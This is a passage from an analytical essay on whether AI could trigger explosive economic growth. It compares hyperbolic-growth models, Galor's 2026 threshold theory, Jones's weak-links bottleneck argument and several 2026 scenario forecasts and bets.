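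Kremer's general model leads to the same inequality, with labour's exponent α in place of β, so in this respect an economy of AI workers would resemble a Malthusian one. But if land's share is one-third, which Kremer called generous, and returns to research are at their modern value of 0.32, the ancient economy narrowly fails to satisfy the inequality. Returns to research may well have been higher when there was less to know, but nobody has measured them.

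The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts follow trivially from a knife edge, because growth diminishes if returns are slightly below constant and becomes infinite if they are slightly above. The case for explosive growth does depend on which side of this threshold the economy falls. But any β above 0.68 produces the acceleration. Steady growth requires an exact value, because when every input is accumulable, growth stays constant only if the sum is exactly 1.

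The stronger objection is that the condition assumes AI can do nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI has that ability.

### One curve, several steps or a single break

Ben Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that long-run economic history offers very little support for hyperbolic growth. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

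Whether population growth appears to accelerate after the year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. Kremer used 170 million, which implies that population grew by 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.073% over the next sixteen hundred. He also printed the demographer John Durand's range for the same year, which has a midpoint of 300 million. With that figure, the two rates are about 0.043% and 0.037%, so the acceleration disappears.

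A detailed reply under Garfinkel's post accepted that the data from 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. But it argued that excluding them removes only one piece of evidence, since growth also accelerated over longer periods and within the better data after 1500. Roodman had also tested the effect of errors by scaling the oldest figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones. This moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. The test covers estimates that are all too high or all too low, but it can't show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps.

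The economist Robin Hanson modelled the steps directly in 2000, treating world output over two million years as a sum of exponential processes. Each was present from the beginning, but the faster ones started very small. For example, an activity that makes up a millionth of the economy and doubles every 15 years will match the rest of the economy after about 300 years if the rest doesn't grow. The economy then seems to change suddenly, although each activity is still growing at the same rate as before. Hanson extrapolated from the past steps to a new one in which output would double in days.

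Roodman disputed some of Hanson's early population figures but didn't have clearly better ones. Roodman also pointed out that an endless series of ever-faster steps would reach a singularity too, so rejecting the smooth curve doesn't rule out an explosion. Rejecting the curve does weaken the forecast, because the 2047 date depends on it and Hanson's prediction of a next step is based on very few earlier steps. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, judges the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration.

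Ron Nielsen takes the opposite view to Garfinkel, arguing that historical population and output follow hyperbolas so closely that there was no Malthusian stagnation and no later take-off, and therefore nothing for Galor's theory to explain. For population, this argument is mistaken because Malthusian stagnation refers to income per person. In Kremer's derivation, income per person stays at exactly m while population grows hyperbolically. Larger populations also produce faster progress in Galor and Weil's model, so both theories predict accelerating population growth while incomes are stagnant.

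Nielsen's separate claim, that the shape of a graph of income per person doesn't prove a change of regime, is more interesting, and it is right. If output and population both grow hyperbolically but approach infinity at different dates, income per person is the ratio of two hyperbolas. If those dates are 2000 for output and 2050 for population, income per person rises by only 7% between the years 1 and 1500, by another 14% up to 1800, and by 60% between 1800 and 1950. The graph looks like stagnation followed by a take-off, even though the equations never change.

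The income data cannot establish the alternative either. Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per person are $467 for the year 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500. These are rough guesses, and a curve drawn through three of them is weak evidence. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income had moved with population, so the extra dates in that series add no independent evidence about income. The better evidence for stagnation comes from Ashraf and Galor (2011), who compared countries and found that better land and technology went with denser populations but not with higher incomes. A pair of hyperbolas doesn't explain that pattern, or why births later fell.

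The case for AI-driven growth would still stand even if past growth did not follow a smooth curve. Davidson notes that many models built only to explain recent, steady growth also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find the feedback mechanism persuasive even if it explains the past poorly. But the case would lose the claim that this feedback has already operated for ten thousand years, which is the main reason to expect that nothing else would impede it.

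## Galor's 2026 theory of an AI transition and the case for bottlenecks

Growth can change abruptly without following a hyperbola. In Galor's account of the years around 1800, the economy looked stable until its old equilibrium disappeared. *The Third Great Transition* (Galor 2026), dated 23 November 2026, makes a similar argument about AI. It tries to explain why AI has improved enormously while productivity across the economy has not grown any faster. Galor argues that a transition on the scale of the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions may be approaching even while productivity growth remains steady.

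In his essay on the Nobel prize, written five months before the November paper, Galor did not discuss AI and ranked invention behind schooling and smaller families. The November paper puts invention at the centre. The two positions are compatible, because the essay was mainly about how countries reach the technological frontier, but his emphasis has changed.

### How steady growth could end

In Galor's theory, AI advances have diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier. AI capability therefore grows in line with technological knowledge, and productivity growth can look stable. But the absolute level of capability keeps rising and eventually reaches a cognitive threshold at which AI can innovate without people. The old balanced-growth path then disappears. As AI improves AI, the economy moves either to a much higher constant growth rate or to growth that accelerates forever.

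A toy example with invented numbers, much simpler than a real growth model, shows how growth can stay steady for a long time and then change suddenly. Suppose human research raises technology, A, by 2% a year, and AI capability, M, grows at 2% × A/M a year. When M is a fifth of A, AI capability grows by 10% a year. As M catches up with A, its growth rate falls towards 2%, and from then on the two rise together. If both equal 1 at that point and the threshold is M = 4, capability takes about 70 years to reach it, and technology grows at 2% a year throughout.

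After that, the outcome depends on how much AI research adds to the growth rate of technology. If it adds a fixed 8 percentage points, technology keeps growing at 10% a year. If it adds 2 points for each unit of M, growth also starts at 10%, but it reaches 18% when M has doubled to 8 and continues to rise. In practice, research gets harder as technology advances, so growth keeps accelerating only if better AI more than makes up for that. Erdil and Besiroglu's returns-to-scale condition addresses the same problem.

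### Comparing the two transitions

| | Around 1800 | AI transition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow variable | Population, which rises with technology | Absolute level of AI capability |
| What looks stable meanwhile | Income per person | Productivity growth |
| Threshold | Rate of progress at which parents find education worthwhile | Level of capability at which AI innovates without people |
| Equilibrium that vanishes | Malthusian stagnation | Balanced growth |
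| New engine | Human capital, helped by falling births | AI that improves AI |
| New regime | Balanced growth | Much faster balanced growth, or endless acceleration |

The rows match well, but the thresholds are of different kinds. Before 1800, technological progress itself had to speed up until parents responded, so a statistician with good data could have seen a change coming. In the AI version, capability can reach the threshold without any warning sign in productivity growth.

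The bigger difference is that parents' choices would no longer drive the transition. In the earlier transition, those choices produced educated workers, who sped up innovation, and lowered births, so population stopped absorbing the gains. AI systems would take over the role of speeding up innovation. The closest thing to a parental choice is probably a company's decision about how much computing power to devote to research and how much of that research to hand to machines. A company can change that decision within months, whereas families took generations to change theirs. A company can also decide against automating research, or a government can forbid it, but nobody could have stopped millions of parents from sending their children to school.

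Nothing obviously takes over human capital's role in lowering births, and perhaps nothing needs to, since births have already fallen. But ordinary incomes may not rise with the value of AI as they did with the value of human capital. Workers own their human capital, so they could earn more as it became more valuable, whereas AI capability belongs to whoever owns the machines.

### Weak links

Charles Jones instead explains steady growth by weak links, which are tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back total output because the other tasks depend on them. His paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, appeared in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and 冷眸 (2026) published it in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*. In one of its examples, a brittle rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger even though most of the shuttle worked.

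Suppose a job consists of ten necessary tasks that each take an hour. If software makes nine of them instantaneous, the job takes one hour instead of ten. Output rises tenfold, and no further improvement to the software can raise it. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instantaneous, output rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s).

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Largest possible rise in output | Extra growth per year if this takes 30 years |
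|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.07% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 times | 8.0% |
| 99% | 100 times | 16.6% |

Jones gets the same formula from a model with an easy task and a hard one:

1/Y = 1/X_easy + 1/X_hard

Y is output, and X_easy and X_hard are the amounts of an easy task and a hard task that get done. Y cannot exceed X_hard, even if X_easy becomes infinite. The easy task's initial share of the economy is s. For software, s is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Balsinde (2026) reports this example from a talk by Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

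Even with this ceiling, though, automating 90% of all work within a generation would be the greatest economic change in two centuries. Weak links imply modest growth only if automation covers a small part of the economy or spreads slowly.

They also depend on the assumed elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones's example sets it at 1/2. At 1, output has no ceiling. A millionfold increase in software would raise output by about 32% instead of 2%, and more software would raise it further. Estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1, which explains much of the gap between forecasts. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating just 13% of tasks makes growth explosive, but the model assumes an elasticity of 1, which rules out such bottlenecks.

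### Automating invention

The weak-links argument goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which treats AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. When machines make a task cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the tasks that still need people make up a larger share of the economy. Rapid automation can therefore continue for generations while growth stays steady.

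The same logic applies to research. Clancy writes in *What if we could automate invention?* that growth accelerates if machines take over invention completely, but stays steady if people still have to do some sufficiently important part of it. So Jones's view is closer to Galor's than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Galor's threshold is the point at which invention no longer needs people, and Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year once AI has automated nearly all the weak links.

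Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to estimate how long that might take. They looked at key sectors of the US economy and found that, task by task, the productivity of capital had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour. Automation pays mainly because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Even so, their simulations put output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps visible some time after 2100. (The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.)

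In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model leaves out AI's ability to improve itself and takes its parameters from the past. Galor's theory would commit him to a similar objection. If a threshold exists, data from before it cannot show how the economy behaves beyond it, and a century of slow automation would look the same whether or not a break was coming.

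*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. In its model, advances in one research sector help the others, and higher output funds more research. A simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity in the model if automation spreads fast enough.

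Galor could therefore reply to Jones that weak links explain why the calm lasts, and that an AI capable of innovating alone would start removing them, for instance by designing better robots. This reply holds only if the AI can in fact innovate alone. Galor's threshold is cognitive, but a lot of research consists of building apparatus, growing cells and waiting to see whether patients recover. If those steps stay slow, they could still limit invention even if an AI passed every test of reasoning.

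### Growth over the next decade

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but doubt that GDP will explode too. They suggest 4–5% annual growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They recommend thinking about the level of GDP before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which is already massive. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

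They agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour. In their view, it would take all of the following to make it happen soon:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not on personal relationships, messy jobs or scarce physical goods that machines cannot fully supply.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
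- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

The list is probably too strict. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth reaches 30% with no technological progress, provided that AI workers are cheap enough. But the point about spending is strong because it doesn't depend on any limit to what AI can do, since people may want a human teacher or a house by the sea regardless.

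Galor's theory is mainly relevant to the item about research. It gives no reason to think that people will buy what the machines make or that companies will reorganise quickly. Galor and the pair of Moll and Imas may not disagree about timing, since Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and Galor's threshold has no date and is compatible with 4% growth until 2040. Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. That bet tests the more extreme forecasts, but they could win it even with growth of 12%, far above their own baseline.

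Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, compare three possible paths to 2030, and attach no probabilities to them.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Effects on work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment down by about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed; labour's share of income down from 60% to 45% |

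In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher elsewhere than they would otherwise have been. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers implied a scenario close to the substantial one.

In the model's substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks by the start of 2030, people use it in 40% of cases, and each use cuts costs by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. Labour receives 60% of income. Multiplying these four quantities gives a productivity increase of roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3%. Much of the rest of the rise in GDP comes from additional capital.

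All five authors wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Korinek leads research at the company. Jones is on leave from Stanford and has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. Anthropic approached Jones only after the weak-links article was in proof, so the job cannot explain that article's conclusions. Whether the company influenced the scenarios is harder to judge, but they range so widely that they hardly amount to advertising.

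Korinek and colleagues' model has no loop in which AI research produces better AI, and this omission matters more for Galor. They point out that the model therefore cannot produce a singularity and that their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Research gets a fixed share of GDP, so a 32% larger economy spends 32% more on it, but that eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 10%, and the gain takes decades. Korinek is also one of the economists behind the six-year simulation, and Cole reports his warning that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

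Galor could fairly object that the scenarios exclude the mechanism in dispute. But they show that very fast growth can occur without a new growth regime. The 15% growth comes from machines taking over a large block of work within a few years, and in this model growth slows again once they have done so. A year of double-digit growth would therefore be weak evidence for Galor's theory unless machines had also begun to do research without people.

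### How close is the threshold?

Researchers can directly test how much AI does without people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a person would need to do them. In the figures Jones cites, that length rose from 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by mid-2026.

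These figures fit poorly with the theory's quiet phase. Jones also cites an estimate that the effective computing power used to train AI grows about tenfold each year, while technology in the wider economy grows by a percent or two. Capability and technology can grow at the same rate only if a huge gain on such measures is a small gain in the capability that matters for innovation. That may well be true, but then we can't tell from a 12-hour task length how far away the threshold is.

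METR's measure also counts a task as within AI's reach if AI completes it only half the time. This matters when tasks are weak links, meaning that one failure makes the whole project fail. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, AI would complete all five about 3% of the time. With a 25% success rate on each task, that would fall to 0.1%, and with 90% it would rise to 59%. Real projects allow second attempts, and failures are not independent, so these are not forecasts. But doubling the success rate on each task from 25% to 50% makes AI 32 times as likely to complete all five unaided, which is one way that steady improvement could produce a sudden change.

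A further obstacle is that an AI innovating without people would have to choose what to work on. Jones's example of an AI discovery is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that worked out the structures of more than 200 million proteins from their amino-acid sequences, but people chose that problem. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.
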